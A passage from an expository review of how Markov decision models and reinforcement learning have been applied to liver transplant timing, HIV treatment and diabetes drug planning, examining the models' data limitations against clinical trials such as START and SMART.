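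Kaufman and colleagues asked whether ambiguity could explain the early transplants. They defined a patient's implied confidence level as the smallest $\omega$ at which the robust policy's threshold equals the score at which she had her transplant. For the 60-year-old hepatitis patient, a transplant at MELD 20 would match the robust policy for any $\omega$ from 0.159 to 0.902, so her implied level would be 0.159. This measure allows comparisons between patients with different diseases and donors, because a transplant six points below the threshold may be cautious for one patient and extreme for another.

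They applied it to 693 people who had received a living donor's liver. Of these, 16.2% had the transplant at a score above the point-estimate threshold and 3.6% exactly at it. Another 26.7% had it at a lower score that matched the robust policy for some confidence level up to 99.9%. The remaining 53.5% had it earlier than even the most conservative robust policy advised. The pattern was the same for the 296 women in the 2011 abstract. Of these women, 72.6% had the transplant earlier than the robust policy advised at a confidence level of 99.5%, and only three had waited longer than the point-estimate policy recommended.

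The researchers fit the confidence level to each patient separately, so any score between the two thresholds will match some value of it. A doctor who operated early because the donor was about to move abroad would also be assigned an implied confidence level. The 26.7% therefore does not show how many patients had doctors who were guarding against uncertain probabilities. Kaufman and colleagues say they have no evidence that ambiguity explains the decisions, or that anyone involved used such a model.

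The 53.5% are more informative because no amount of ambiguity of this kind can explain them. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a majority of transplants may be happening too soon. In 2011 they had listed other possibilities: doctors may be risk-averse, they may weigh factors the model leaves out, or the model may be wrong. Several of the model's assumptions favour waiting. It assumes that the donor is always available, but a real donor may change her mind or fall ill. It also gives days spent waiting the same weight as any other days, although a patient may feel wretched even at a low MELD score.

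The choice of patients also exaggerates the pattern, because the cohort contains only people who received a living donor's liver. It leaves out anyone who planned to wait until MELD 26 but died at 22. It also leaves out anyone who reached a high score and then received a deceased donor's liver, which is likely because the American system gives priority to the sickest patients. The patients who followed the model's advice most closely are therefore the most likely to be missing. The comparison shows that recipients had their transplants at low scores, but not how many patients and doctors chose to act early, or why.

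### Survival benefit at low scores

A later study suggests that early transplants may often have been sensible. *Survival Benefit of Living-Donor Liver Transplant* (Jackson, Malamon and colleagues, 2022) used the national registry to compare 2,820 recipients of a living donor's liver with 116,455 people on the waiting list between 2012 and 2021. It grouped patients by MELD-Na, a version of the score that also includes blood sodium.

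At scores of 6 to 10, mortality was similar, at 60 deaths per 1,000 patient-years after transplant and 56 on the list. At scores of 11 to 13, recipients had a 36% lower risk of death in the first year (95% confidence interval 12% to 53%), after adjustment for age, sex and diagnosis. At 14 to 16, the risk was 53% lower. The operation carries an early risk, so Jackson and colleagues also calculated how long recipients' average survival takes to catch up with that of people on the list. It took 471 days at the lowest scores, 219 days at 11 to 13 and 1 day at 20 to 26.

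The benefit begins at MELD 11, far below the average point-estimate threshold of 26.8 for hepatitis. It is also below the other disease group's threshold of 17.1, and slightly below that group's robust threshold of 12.8. These figures are not directly comparable, because Jackson and colleagues compared having a living donor's transplant with staying on the list, whereas the models compare having it now with having it later from the same donor. Suppose a patient at MELD 12 would live for 5 years without a transplant, 10 years with one now, and 11 years if she waits until MELD 16. The registry comparison would correctly show a large benefit at MELD 12, even though the model would correctly recommend waiting.

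The groups also differed in ways the adjustment may not have accounted for. Recipients were younger and better educated, and 24% of them had bile-duct diseases, compared with 7% of those on the list. Jackson and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out selection bias. They argue, without testing it, that the bias works in both directions, since some recipients were sicker than their scores indicated and others healthier. Their estimate that a transplant adds 13 to 17 years of life is even weaker, because it extrapolates survival to 27 years and then subtracts the median time spent on the waiting list. That median does not measure survival without a transplant, since people also leave the list when they receive a liver.

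The registry results do raise doubt about life expectancy after transplant, which neither model treated as uncertain. For the 60-year-old hepatitis patient, Kaufman and colleagues' figures imply about 1,400 discounted days after a transplant at MELD 6, or just under four years. Better survival after the operation would lower her threshold, just as a better donor organ does. The clinical data behind the models also predate the antiviral drugs that now cure hepatitis C. By the time of the registry study, patients with hepatitis C cirrhosis made up fewer than 1% of living-donor recipients. An outdated estimate can be very precise, and widening the uncertainty set around the transition matrix does not protect against it.

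### Current models of liver offers

Recent work has concentrated on deceased donors, who provide about 95% of the livers transplanted in the United States. For these livers, the decision is whether to accept a particular one or wait for a better one. Researchers have trained a reinforcement learning algorithm directly on candidates' records, and have also built simulations of transplant centres' current practice. Luo, Lavieri and colleagues (2025) used national data from 2010 to 2023 in *Evaluating Liver Graft Acceptance Policies Using a Continuous-Time Markov Chain Simulation Framework*.

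In their model, a patient's health can change and organs can be offered at any moment instead of once a day. The waiting time for each event follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the event in the next hour does not depend on how long the patient has already waited. For each combination of MELD score and organ quality, the estimated rate of offers is one divided by the average time between them. Luo and colleagues compared the exponential with several alternatives and found it fitted best, although statistical tests rejected it for a minority of the combinations.

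They used a randomised policy instead of computing an optimal one. They calculated how often candidates in each state accepted organs of each quality, then had the simulated candidates accept at random with those probabilities. This represents current practice without assuming that doctors are optimising anything. Each run gives the probability of surviving for one year after the transplant.

Under current practice, one-year survival was 90.5% and the average wait was 73 days. Raising all acceptance rates by 25% cut the wait to 61 days but increased survival only to 90.6%, and average survival after transplant stayed at about 10.3 years. Luo and colleagues conclude that centres should accept a broader range of suitable organs and that this would improve survival. Their results are good evidence that waits would be shorter but very weak evidence that survival would improve.

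The rates in this simulation are again point estimates. Luo and colleagues varied the acceptance rates and the supply of organs by 25%, but they did not vary the rates at which patients get sicker, which caused the problem in the living-donor models.

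## HIV: when to start, when to interrupt and which drugs to give

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell that the immune system depends on. Doctors track the infection by measuring the CD4 count (cells per cubic millimetre of blood) and the viral load (copies of the virus per millilitre). Without treatment the CD4 count tends to fall, until infections that a healthy person would resist become fatal. Combinations of three or more drugs came into wide use in the mid-to-late 1990s and made HIV a chronic condition for many patients. But the early drugs had unpleasant side effects, and a virus that becomes resistant to one drug may resist related drugs the patient has never taken. Doctors therefore had to decide when to start treatment, whether a patient could safely take breaks from it, and which drugs to use in which order.

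Researchers have applied sequential decision models to all three questions. Large randomised trials have addressed the first two, so the models' advice on those can be compared with experimental evidence.

### When to start

The first model came from the University of Pittsburgh, where researchers had already built the liver transplant models. Shechter (2006) developed it in a doctoral dissertation, *When to Initiate, When to Switch, and How to Sequence HIV Therapies*, and Bailey and Shechter (2008) published it with colleagues in *The Optimal Time to Initiate HIV Therapy Under Ordered Health States*. American guidelines at the time advised patients to start treatment when their CD4 count fell below 200 and to wait while it was above 350. Experts disagreed about when to start between those values.

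The state is the patient's CD4 count in one of four ranges: 0 to 49, 50 to 199, 200 to 349, and 350 or more. Each month the patient either starts therapy or waits. If $L(s)$ is the life expectancy in months of someone who starts in range $s$, and $p(j\mid s)$ is the probability that an untreated patient moves from range $s$ to range $j$ in a month, the Bellman recursion is

$$v(s)=\max\Big\{1+\sum_j p(j\mid s)\,v(j),\;\;L(s)\Big\}.$$

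This model has the same form as the liver model, but with therapy in place of the transplant and no discounting. Shechter estimated that a 45-year-old man would live another 6.3 years if he started therapy in the lowest range, and 11.6, 17.3 or 24.8 years if he started in successively higher ranges.

Starting immediately in every range is optimal exactly when, in each range, starting now is at least as good as waiting one month and then starting:

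$$L(s)\;\ge\;1+\sum_j p(j\mid s)\,L(j)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

A patient with a count of 350 or more who waits a month gains 0.083 years without drugs. He has a 0.12% chance of dying in that month, an average loss of 0.0012 × 24.8 = 0.030 years. If his count drops into the next range, he loses about 7.5 years, the difference between 24.8 and 17.3. By this rough calculation, waiting is the worse choice if the monthly chance of such a drop is more than about 0.7%.

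Shechter's main estimates satisfied the condition in all four ranges, so the best policy was to start at once whatever the count. Waiting while the count was above 350 and starting once it fell below, one reading of the guidelines, gave a patient in the top range 18.0 years instead of 24.8. Shechter also scaled down all the life expectancies after starting treatment by a common factor, which could represent a patient who takes the drugs irregularly. The advice did not change until they fell to 43% of his estimates. One of his theorems implies that a month's delay reduced life expectancy by at least 1.3 months in every range. When he counted quality-adjusted years, waiting became optimal in some range only when the value of life on the drugs fell to 34% or 29% of the value of life without them, depending on which of two published sets of quality weights he used.

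### Most of the untreated deaths were assumptions

The weak part of the model is the table of transition probabilities for untreated patients. Shechter estimated them from the Veterans Aging Cohort Study, which had laboratory records for 25,550 people with HIV in American veterans' hospitals. He kept the 3,038 men who were aged 40 to 50 at their first CD4 measurement, had at least two measurements and seemed never to have taken HIV drugs. As in the liver data, patients had blood tests at irregular intervals, so he estimated monthly values from a curve through each man's measurements. He used a cubic spline for the 1,350 men with four or more measurements and a straight line for the other 1,688.

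Only 157 of these men died before starting therapy. The records of another 2,690, or 89%, end because they started it. This censoring was informed, as in the liver data, because men tended to start therapy when their counts were low. Each month, 7.6% of untreated men in the lowest range began treatment, compared with 2.1% in the highest. The men at greatest risk were therefore leaving the untreated group before that risk could show up as deaths.

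If the analyst ignores these departures, the estimated life expectancy of an untreated man with fewer than 50 CD4 cells is 14.4 years. Shechter recognised that this was far too high. A published estimate from before combination therapy put median survival at about one year for counts of 50 or less. He therefore decided by hand what would have happened to the men who started treatment if they had gone without it. In his main scenario, 90% of those who started treatment in the lowest CD4 range would otherwise have died within the month, as would 40% in the 50-to-199 range, 5% in the next and 2% in the highest.

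These assumptions account for most of the deaths in the model. In the 50-to-199 range, 4.9% of men started therapy each month. Assuming that 40% of them would have died raises the monthly risk of death from the recorded 0.27% to 2.21%. The table shows how the results varied with this assumption when survival after starting therapy was held at the main estimates.

| Assumed fate of men who started therapy | Monthly risk of death, CD4 50 to 199 | Untreated life expectancy, CD4 50 to 199 | Untreated life expectancy, CD4 350 or more | Best policy |
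|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.27% | 19.1 years | 23.6 years | Not computed |
| Fewer deaths | 0.75% | 7.2 years | 11.1 years | Wait below 200, start at 200 or above |
| Main scenario | 2.21% | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | Start at once |
| More deaths | 3.66% | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | Start at once |

Shechter chose the main scenario because its life expectancies looked plausible compared with published figures. They match well for the sickest patients but poorly for the others. The published source gave a median survival of 9.1 years for untreated patients with counts above 200, whereas the main scenario gives average survival of only 4.7 and 6.3 years in the two upper ranges. The scenario with fewer deaths gives 9.2 and 11.1 years. It fits better at the counts where the guidelines were in dispute, but worse for the sickest patients.

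More records of the same kind would not resolve this, because they would not show how long the men who started therapy would have lived without it. A confidence interval around the counts, like those Kaufman and colleagues built for the liver model, would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### How noise can look like recovery

Under the policy in the second row of the table, the patients in greatest need of treatment wait and the healthier ones start. Shechter called this counter-intuitive but pointed out that the choice made very little difference, since in the lowest range waiting was worth 6.38 years and starting was worth 6.34.

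The probable cause is a combination of two reasonable modelling choices. Untreated patients rarely recover, but CD4 counts vary a great deal from one test to the next, and Shechter deliberately used curves that pass through every measurement, so some of these fluctuations cross the boundaries between ranges. The model treats each upward crossing as an improvement in health, and it gives a man who starts therapy after one the longer survival of men who started in the higher range. Moving from the lowest range to the next raises life expectancy by 5.3 years, and Shechter reports a monthly chance of upward movement of about 4%. If that held in the lowest range, waiting a month would add about 0.21 years for possible recovery and 0.08 years for the month itself. The risk of dying subtracts 0.24 years in the scenario with fewer deaths, which makes waiting the better choice in the model, and 0.53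 years in the main scenario, which makes starting better.

Shechter's sensitivity test supports this explanation. With smoother curves, which remove much of the fluctuation, starting at once was best in every scenario he tried.

*Optimal Time to Initiate HIV Therapy* (Shechter, Bailey and colleagues, 2005) used an earlier version of the model and reported a more worrying result. With CD4 counts divided into five ranges, the computed policy was to start treatment below 50, wait from 50 to 499, and start at 500 or above. A patient with a count of 60 would have waited, against all medical advice. The differences between policies were not trivial this time, and in the range from 200 to 349 the computed policy was worth 15.2 years, compared with 12.6 for starting immediately. This version used much longer untreated life expectancies than the dissertation's main scenario, from 3.9 to 13.9 years,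 and different survival estimates after starting. Shechter and colleagues wrote that the form of the policy was unexpected and needed further investigation.

Within a year, the same group had reversed its advice for everyone with a count between 50 and 499, using the same kind of model. The optimisation was exact both times, but the inputs had changed. The 2005 version shows that exact optimisation can produce poor advice from poor inputs if nobody notices that the answer is odd.

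### The gap between early and late starters

The advice to start early also depends on $L(s)$, particularly on how much longer patients live if they start with higher CD4 counts. Shechter had 762 suitable patients, of whom 137 died during follow-up. Because follow-up lasted only six or seven years, he estimated how much HIV raised the death rate in each CD4 range, compared with HIV-negative veterans, and applied these ratios to standard life tables.

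The life expectancy of 24.8 years for the top range is based on 16 deaths among 210 men, and the 17.3 years for the next range is based on 22 deaths among 159. The crude ratio of these risks is 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 1.01. This comparison ignores differences in age and length of follow-up, but it shows how little data supports the 7.5-year gap.

Shechter tested the survival estimates by raising or lowering all of them by 10%, which leaves the ratio between early and late starters unchanged. But if both groups had the same life expectancy, say 21 years, a man in the top range would gain 0.083 years by waiting a month and lose 0.025 years through the risk of death, so waiting would be better. The comparison was also observational. Men who started with high counts may have seen doctors more often or taken their drugs more reliably, but in the model, the whole difference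 in survival is due to when they started.

Other assumptions, by contrast, made waiting look better than it was. Shechter gave patients the same life expectancy however long they had waited, although they would be older by then. He also assumed that treatment after the first prescription would follow current practice. *Should Expectations about the Rate of New Antiretroviral Drug Development Impact the Timing of HIV Treatment Initiation and Expectations about Treatment Benefits?* examined a related assumption with a different simulation. Regulators had been approving nearly two new HIV drugs a year, and when the simulated patients could use future drugs, the best starting threshold rose to 500 for most of them. Resistance matters less if new drugs keep arriving, so there is less reason to save the existing ones.

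### What START found

The START trial randomised people who had never been treated and had CD4 counts above 500. One group started therapy immediately and the other waited until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS. Patient Care Online reported that experts disagreed about whether such a trial was feasible, valuable or ethical, and asked whether observational data alone could support a decision with such large costs.

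The trial enrolled 4,685 people and followed them for an average of three years before its main results appeared in 2015. The primary endpoint was a serious AIDS-related illness, a serious illness unrelated to AIDS (such as a heart attack or cancer), or death from any cause. It occurred in 42 people who started treatment immediately and 96 who waited. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in the two groups over time, was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.62).

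START tested two rules that the investigators had chosen in advance, not a computed or learned policy. Immediate treatment was better even for people with high counts, which agrees with Shechter's advice, but this is weaker support for the model than it appears. The discredited 2005 version had also advised patients to start at counts of 500 or above. Its bad advice concerned patients with lower counts, whom START did not randomise. The trial's result is therefore consistent with both sets of inputs, even though they lead to sharply different advice for most patients.

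START also does not support the size of the predicted benefit. The main scenario implies that about 1.4% of untreated men with counts of 350 or more die each year. In START's deferred group, 21 of 2,359 people died over three years, or about 0.3% a year. The two populations were very different, since Shechter's men were middle-aged veterans and START recruited younger people in many countries. Many people in the deferred group also started therapy during the trial. Even so, a fivefold difference is a reason to doubt that delaying treatment while the count is above 350 shortens life by 6.8 years. The trial was too short to measure life expectancy, and too few people died to show clearly that early treatment reduced mortality.

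A patient deciding whether to start treatment needs to know whether starting early helps or harms, and the evidence that it helps is now very strong. However, modellers can't use the START trial's results to check most of the probabilities in their transition table.

### Learning when to interrupt treatment

Before these trials, some doctors hoped that patients could take planned breaks from their drugs. In a structured treatment interruption, the patient alternates between periods on and off therapy. The breaks relieve side effects, and the rebounding virus may stimulate an immune response. A few patients who had been through repeated interruptions kept the virus under control without drugs.

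In *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006) asked whether reinforcement learning could find a good schedule of treatment interruptions from patient records, without a model of the disease. They had no suitable records, so they generated artificial ones from six published differential equations. The equations track healthy and infected cells of two types (CD4 cells and macrophages), free virus, and the cytotoxic T-cells that attack infected cells.

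In these equations, an untreated infection can settle into either of two stable states. In the unhealthy state, the patient has about 164 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre and a viral load of nearly 64,000. In the healthy state, the immune system holds the viral load at 415 and the CD4 count is about 968. An untreated infection that begins with a single virus particle per millilitre always ends in the unhealthy state. A good drug schedule moves the patient close enough to the healthy state that the immune system can then reach it without drugs.

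Every five days, the program chooses one of four options: both of two drugs, either one alone, or neither. It tries to minimise the total discounted cost, where the cost of one five-day period is

$$c=0.1\,V+20{,}000\,\epsilon_1^2+2{,}000\,\epsilon_2^2-1{,}000\,E.$$

Here $V$ is the viral load, $E$ is the number of cytotoxic T-cells per millilitre, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure the effect of the two drugs, which is 0.7 and 0.3 respectively when the patient takes them and zero otherwise. The discount factor is 0.98 per period, so costs a year ahead count about a quarter as much as present ones.

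#### Fitted Q iteration

The algorithm, fitted Q iteration, estimates the long-run cost $Q(x,u)$ of choosing option $u$ for a patient in state $x$ and choosing well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning slightly adjusts a table of these estimates after each observation. Fitted Q iteration reuses the whole set of records many times and replaces the table with a regression, so it can handle continuous measurements.

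1. Collect the records as separate steps, each consisting of a state $x$, the option $u$ chosen, and the state $x'$ five days later.
2. Begin with $\hat Q_1(x,u)=c(x,u)$, the cost of the present period alone.
3. For every recorded step, compute the target $c(x,u)+\gamma\min_{u'}\hat Q_{k-1}(x',u')$. This adds the best available estimate of later costs to the present one.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from $x$ and $u$, and call the result $\hat Q_k$.
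5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, looking one period further ahead each time. Ernst and colleagues did this 400 times.
6. In each state, choose the option with the lowest value of $\hat Q_{400}$.

The regression averaged 50 randomised decision trees. If each $Q_N$ were exact, stopping after $N$ rounds would make the policy worse than the best one by at most $2\gamma^N B_c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $B_c$ is the largest possible cost in a single period. With $\gamma=0.98$ and $N=400$ this is about $1.5B_c$, which is small when the total can reach $50B_c$. The bound does not cover regression errors or states that rarely appear in the records.

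#### Three hundred copies of one patient

Ernst and colleagues generated the records in ten rounds of 30 simulated patients. They followed each patient for 1,000 days, with a treatment decision every five days, for a total of 200 steps. In the first round, the drugs were chosen at random. In later rounds, 85% of decisions followed the policy learned so far and the rest were random. The final data set had 300 patients and 60,000 steps.

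For a patient who began in the unhealthy condition, the learned policy gave active treatment, with some breaks, for about 380 days and no drugs after that. The patient's immune system then kept the virus under control, with more CD4 cells and less virus than under either continuous treatment or no treatment. Even a policy learned from ten patients scored better on the overall objective than those two alternatives.

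All 300 simulated patients followed the same equations with the same parameters and started in the same unhealthy condition, so the data amount to one patient treated in 300 ways. Only the choice of drugs was random. The program also received the exact values of all six quantities, including the numbers of infected cells, which doctors could not measure. The experiment shows that fitted Q iteration can recover a good schedule under these conditions without being given the equations, but not whether that schedule would suit a different patient.

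Ernst and colleagues listed variation between patients first among the difficulties they expected with real data. They suggested adding relevant facts about each patient to the state, such as the type of virus and any drug resistance, but this helps only with measured differences. If a patient's immune response were weaker for unknown reasons, the program could not distinguish him from other patients until the drugs stopped. If his infection had no stable healthy condition, or one that was harder to reach, the virus would return. The policy could put him back on treatment at the next five-day check, but it would be responding to a state that may never have occurred in its data.

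The cost function is a separate problem. In the healthy condition, the term for cytotoxic T-cells contributes about −353 million in every period. Giving both drugs adds slightly less than 10,000, and the viral load in the unhealthy condition adds about 6,400. The program therefore does almost nothing except maximise one type of immune cell. Side effects have almost no weight, and illness and death enter only through the virus and the immune response.

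### The SMART trial of interruptions

A large trial of a different interruption strategy had already stopped by the time Ernst and colleagues published their results. *CD4+ count-guided interruption of antiretroviral treatment* (El-Sadr, Lundgren and colleagues, 2006) reported the SMART trial, which enrolled 5,472 people with CD4 counts above 350. Lundgren gives their median age as 43 and the setting as 318 clinical centres in 33 countries. One group took drugs continuously. The other stayed off them until the count fell below 250, took them until it rose above 350, and then stopped again.

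The trial was meant to run for more than nine years, according to aidsmap's conference report *CROI*, but the investigators ended it after two because interrupting treatment was dangerous. The primary endpoint was death from any cause or a new or recurrent opportunistic disease (an illness that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems). It occurred in 120 people in the interruption group and 47 in the continuous group, a hazard ratio of 2.6 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.7). The hazard ratio for death alone was 1.8 (1.2 to 2.9).

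NEJM Clinician noted that the interruption group took about a third as much medication but had more illness of the kind doctors often attributed to drug toxicity. Doctors had expected that less exposure to the drugs would at least reduce the harm from them. El-Sadr and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.7 (1.1 to 2.5) for major disease of the heart, kidneys or liver. The cause was known for 40 of the 55 deaths in the interruption group. Of those 40, only four were from opportunistic disease, while 11 were from cancers unrelated to HIV and seven were from cardiovascular events.

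Like START, SMART did not test a learned policy. Its interruption rule used two fixed CD4 thresholds and was meant to reduce the amount of medication patients took. Ernst and colleagues computed a schedule for patients with far lower counts. It changed the drugs every five days, and its breaks were meant to provoke an immune response. SMART therefore does not prove that the computed schedule would fail.

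The SMART trial does undermine the way the problem was set up. A model that represents the harm of treatment as a penalty for taking drugs, and the harm of interruption as virus and lost immune cells, cannot represent a heart attack that becomes more likely when treatment stops. Most of the deaths with known causes in the interruption group were of kinds that neither the six equations nor the cost function includes. Even perfect parameter estimates would not have revealed them. Adding a term to the cost function would have been easy, but before the SMART results were published, a modeller might well have given it the wrong sign.

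Shechter varied the quality-of-life burden of being on treatment over a wide range, as the debate at the time suggested, and early treatment remained the best choice. He cited the early termination of the SMART trial as support, but wondered how much of the harm came from the initial delay in treatment.

### Choosing the drugs

Once a patient is on treatment, the doctor has to choose a combination of drugs, and sometimes a new one when the virus becomes resistant. Shechter compares this to issuing goods from a warehouse, a standard problem in operations research. The available therapies are the stock, and using one can make others less effective through cross-resistance. The difference is that unused therapies are worthless if the patient dies. A doctor who saves the best combination for later may never get to use it, but using it badly now may make both it and related therapies ineffective.

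The most direct way to use old records is to find patients similar to the present one and see which drugs worked for them. A kernel is a function $k(x,x_i)$ that measures how similar patient $x$ is to a past patient $x_i$, for instance in the mutations of the virus and the drugs taken so far. The predicted response to combination $a$ is then a weighted average over the past patients who received it:

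$$\hat y(x,a)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}k(x,x_i)}.$$

This approach avoids a single estimate for the whole population by giving the most weight to past patients who most resemble the one being treated. It works well when there is a cluster of similar patients, but the formula returns a prediction even when there isn't. Suppose that one past patient has a weight of 1 and ten others have weights of 0.05 each. The prediction then uses all eleven patients but depends mostly on what happened to the first. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, or about 2.2 in this example.

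Kernel methods also predict only the response to the next drug combination. They do not account for the possibility that a combination which suppresses the virus now may encourage mutations that make it harder to treat later. Reinforcement learning accounts for this by fitting a model of how patients change over time and planning several treatments ahead. However, it has to fit one set of dynamics to many different patients, and errors accumulate as the plan extends into situations that are rare in the records.

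A mixture of experts combines the two. One expert recommends a combination by kernel matching, the other by planning on the fitted model, and a third component, the gate, decides how much to rely on each for the patient at hand. In simple form, with $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, the combined value of combination $a$ is

$$Q(x,a)=g(x)\,Q_{\text{kernel}}(x,a)+\big(1-g(x)\big)\,Q_{\text{model}}(x,a).$$

The gate should be close to 1 when the patient belongs to a cluster of well-documented cases. It should be close to 0 when even the most similar past patients are very different, because the simpler patterns in the fitted model are then safer to rely on than a few poor matches. The analyst trains the gate on the same records, choosing the weights that lead to the best estimated outcomes.

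This solves part of the problem with pooled estimates, since a patient in a large cluster no longer gets advice based on everyone's average. It helps patients who resemble many others, but someone with an unusual virus gets the population model, which is also least reliable for unusual patients. The gate cannot select a good expert if both are bad. The kernel also compares patients only on what their records contain. Two patients with identical viruses and histories may respond differently because one regularly misses doses, but the kernel treats them as the same if the missed doses weren't recorded.

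It is also hard to tell whether a mixture is better, since doctors chose the drugs in the records. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, that a learned policy that outperforms existing practice in a retrospective simulation may have improved on the doctors' decisions or may be a complex imitation of flawed data. The doubt is considerable for HIV, because doctors choose drugs partly by how reliable they expect the patient to be.

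### Inferring how one patient responds

Another approach accepts that patients differ in ways nobody can measure in advance, and tries to learn about each one from his or her response. A hidden-parameter MDP gives every patient $b$ a small set of numbers $\theta_b$ that stay fixed throughout treatment and affect how the disease moves:

$$s'\sim p(s'\mid s,a,\theta_b),\qquad \theta_b\sim p(\theta).$$

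If $\theta_b$ were known, this would be an ordinary MDP for that patient. Since it is unknown, the planner starts with the population distribution $p(\theta)$ and narrows it as measurements arrive. The form of $p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$ is the same for everyone, so the method can use past patients' records to learn how responses vary, and then needs to estimate only the few numbers in $\theta_b$ from the new patient's data. Estimating a complete transition matrix for one person would take far more data than one person can supply.

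*Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Daulton and colleagues, 2017) represents the shared dynamics with a Bayesian neural network, whose inputs include the hidden numbers. The network produces a range of predictions to reflect its uncertainty. After each batch of observations from a new patient, the method updates its estimate of the hidden numbers, simulates the patient with the network, and learns a policy from the simulations. One test used the six-equation HIV model that Ernst and colleagues had used, with its parameters altered so that patients responded differently. The equations contain 20 biological constants, and small changes in them can move the boundary between the healthy and unhealthy conditions, so a schedule that cures one simulated patient may fail in another.

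In this test, the method adapted to new patients faster than methods that had to learn about each one from scratch. But each simulated patient went through several complete courses of treatment, starting over each time. A real patient goes through treatment once, so the method has to choose well while it is still learning how that patient responds.

#### Before the first measurements

An invented example shows what the early period involves. A drug lowers the logarithm of the viral load by $\theta$ per month, and across the population $\theta$ averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each monthly measurement of the fall has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The doctor should switch to another drug if $\theta$ is below 0.6. After $n$ measurements with an average of $\bar y$, the best estimate for the patient is

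$$\hat\theta=\frac{1.0/0.5^2+n\,\bar y/0.3^2}{1/0.5^2+n/0.3^2}.$$

Before any measurements, the estimate is the population average, 1.0, so every patient gets the drug. For a poor responder whose true value is 0.2, the estimate falls on average to about 0.41 after one month and 0.29 after three. Measurement errors delay the switch for some of these patients. One in five would still have an estimate above the threshold after the first month, and about one in 16 after the second.

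So the first prescription comes from the same population estimate that an ordinary model would use, and the poor responder spends at least a month on the wrong drug. This delay does more harm in HIV than in many diseases because resistance develops when suppression is incomplete, and cross-resistance can then weaken other drugs that would have worked. Finding out that the first drug was wrong can therefore make the alternatives less effective. To take this risk into account, the planner must include uncertainty about the patient's response from the first choice onward, as policies trained over a whole population of hidden patient types are intended to do in prostate cancer.

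The method also learns only about conditions the patient has already experienced. Measurements during continuous treatment show how well the drugs suppress the virus, but may show very little about the immune system's ability to control it alone. The schedule computed by Ernst and colleagues depends critically on that ability, and the surest way to measure it is to stop the drugs.

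## Type 2 diabetes: glucose-lowering drugs planned for the worst case

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and produces less insulin over the years. Doctors monitor the disease with the HbA1c test, which measures the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, a reflection of average blood sugar over the past two to three months. Persistently high values raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes, blindness, kidney failure and amputation. Most patients start with metformin tablets. When HbA1c rises again, the doctor can add a second drug or move the patient to insulin injections. Insulin and the sulfonylureas, an older class of tablet, can both cause hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls too low. A severe episode can put the patient in hospital.

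In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton computed when to add each glucose-lowering drug. They objected to point estimates more directly than anyone in the liver or HIV work did, writing that maximum likelihood estimates from population data "cannot capture the natural variation in transition probabilities caused by patient heterogeneity". They used robust planning instead, with an extra parameter that controls how pessimistic the planner is.

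### Ten levels of blood sugar

The state consists of the patient's HbA1c, in one of ten ranges from below 6% to 10% and above, and which of three drugs (metformin, a sulfonylurea and insulin) the patient already takes. Decisions come every three months, the recommended interval between HbA1c tests, starting at diagnosis, at about age 53 for men and 55 for women. Insulin is the last step, and a patient who starts it stays on it.

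For each three-month period the patient earns

$$r=0.25\,(1-D_{\text{hyper}})(1-D_{\text{med}})$$

quality-adjusted life-years. $D_{\text{hyper}}$ is a deduction for the symptoms of high blood sugar when HbA1c is above 8%, and $D_{\text{med}}$ is a deduction for the side effects and burden of the drugs. The counting stops at the first major event, which may be a complication of diabetes, a hypoglycaemic episode that requires hospital treatment, or death. The total therefore measures healthy time before the first such event. A patient who recovers fully from one severe hypoglycaemic episode earns no more from then on than a patient who has died.

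If $\ell$ is the HbA1c range, $m$ the current drugs and $m'$ the drugs after action $a$, the robust version of the Bellman recursion is

$$V_t(\ell,m)=\max_a\Big\{r_t+\lambda\,\big(1-p^E_t(\ell,m,a)\big)\min_{q\in U(\ell)}\sum_{\ell'}q(\ell')\,V_{t+1}(\ell',m')\Big\}.$$

Here $p^E$ is the probability of a major event in the period, $q(\ell')$ is the probability that a patient who avoids one moves to range $\ell'$, and $\lambda$ is the discount factor. Only $q$ has an uncertainty set. The event risks come from mortality tables and the equations of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, a long British trial, and the model treats these risks as exact. It also assumes that each drug lowers HbA1c by the same known percentage in everyone.

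Zhang and colleagues estimated $q$ from the records of a large American health plan. They included patients aged 40 or over who had at least 15 HbA1c results within five years, and reported 337 men and 272 women. An earlier version of the work, in Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Optimal Control for Medical Treatment Decisions* (2014), gives 377 men. The published transition matrices support the higher figure, because their entries are simple fractions and the denominators of the ten rows add up to exactly 377 for men and 272 for women. These totals also suggest that each patient contributed only one transition, although 15 results contain 14 transitions. Some rows are based on very few people. For women with an HbA1c between 9% and 9.5%, every entry is a multiple of a quarter, so the row probably describes four women.

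### Intervals with a budget

In the simplest uncertainty set, each probability in a row has its own lower and upper limit, and the set contains every row that stays within those limits and adds up to one. Zhang and colleagues used 99% confidence limits. For the four women, the estimated chance of moving up one range within three months is 50%, with an interval from 25% to 100%.

These interval sets are easier to compute with than the relative-entropy sets in the liver model, but they allow many entries of a row to sit at their limits at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty budget, $\Gamma$, a device from the wider literature on robust optimisation. If $\hat q$ is the estimate and $\delta^-$ and $\delta^+$ are the distances to its lower and upper limits, each probability in the row has the form

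$$q(\ell')=\hat q(\ell')-\delta^-(\ell')\,z^-(\ell')+\delta^+(\ell')\,z^+(\ell'),\qquad \sum_{\ell'}\big[z^-(\ell')+z^+(\ell')\big]\le\Gamma.$$

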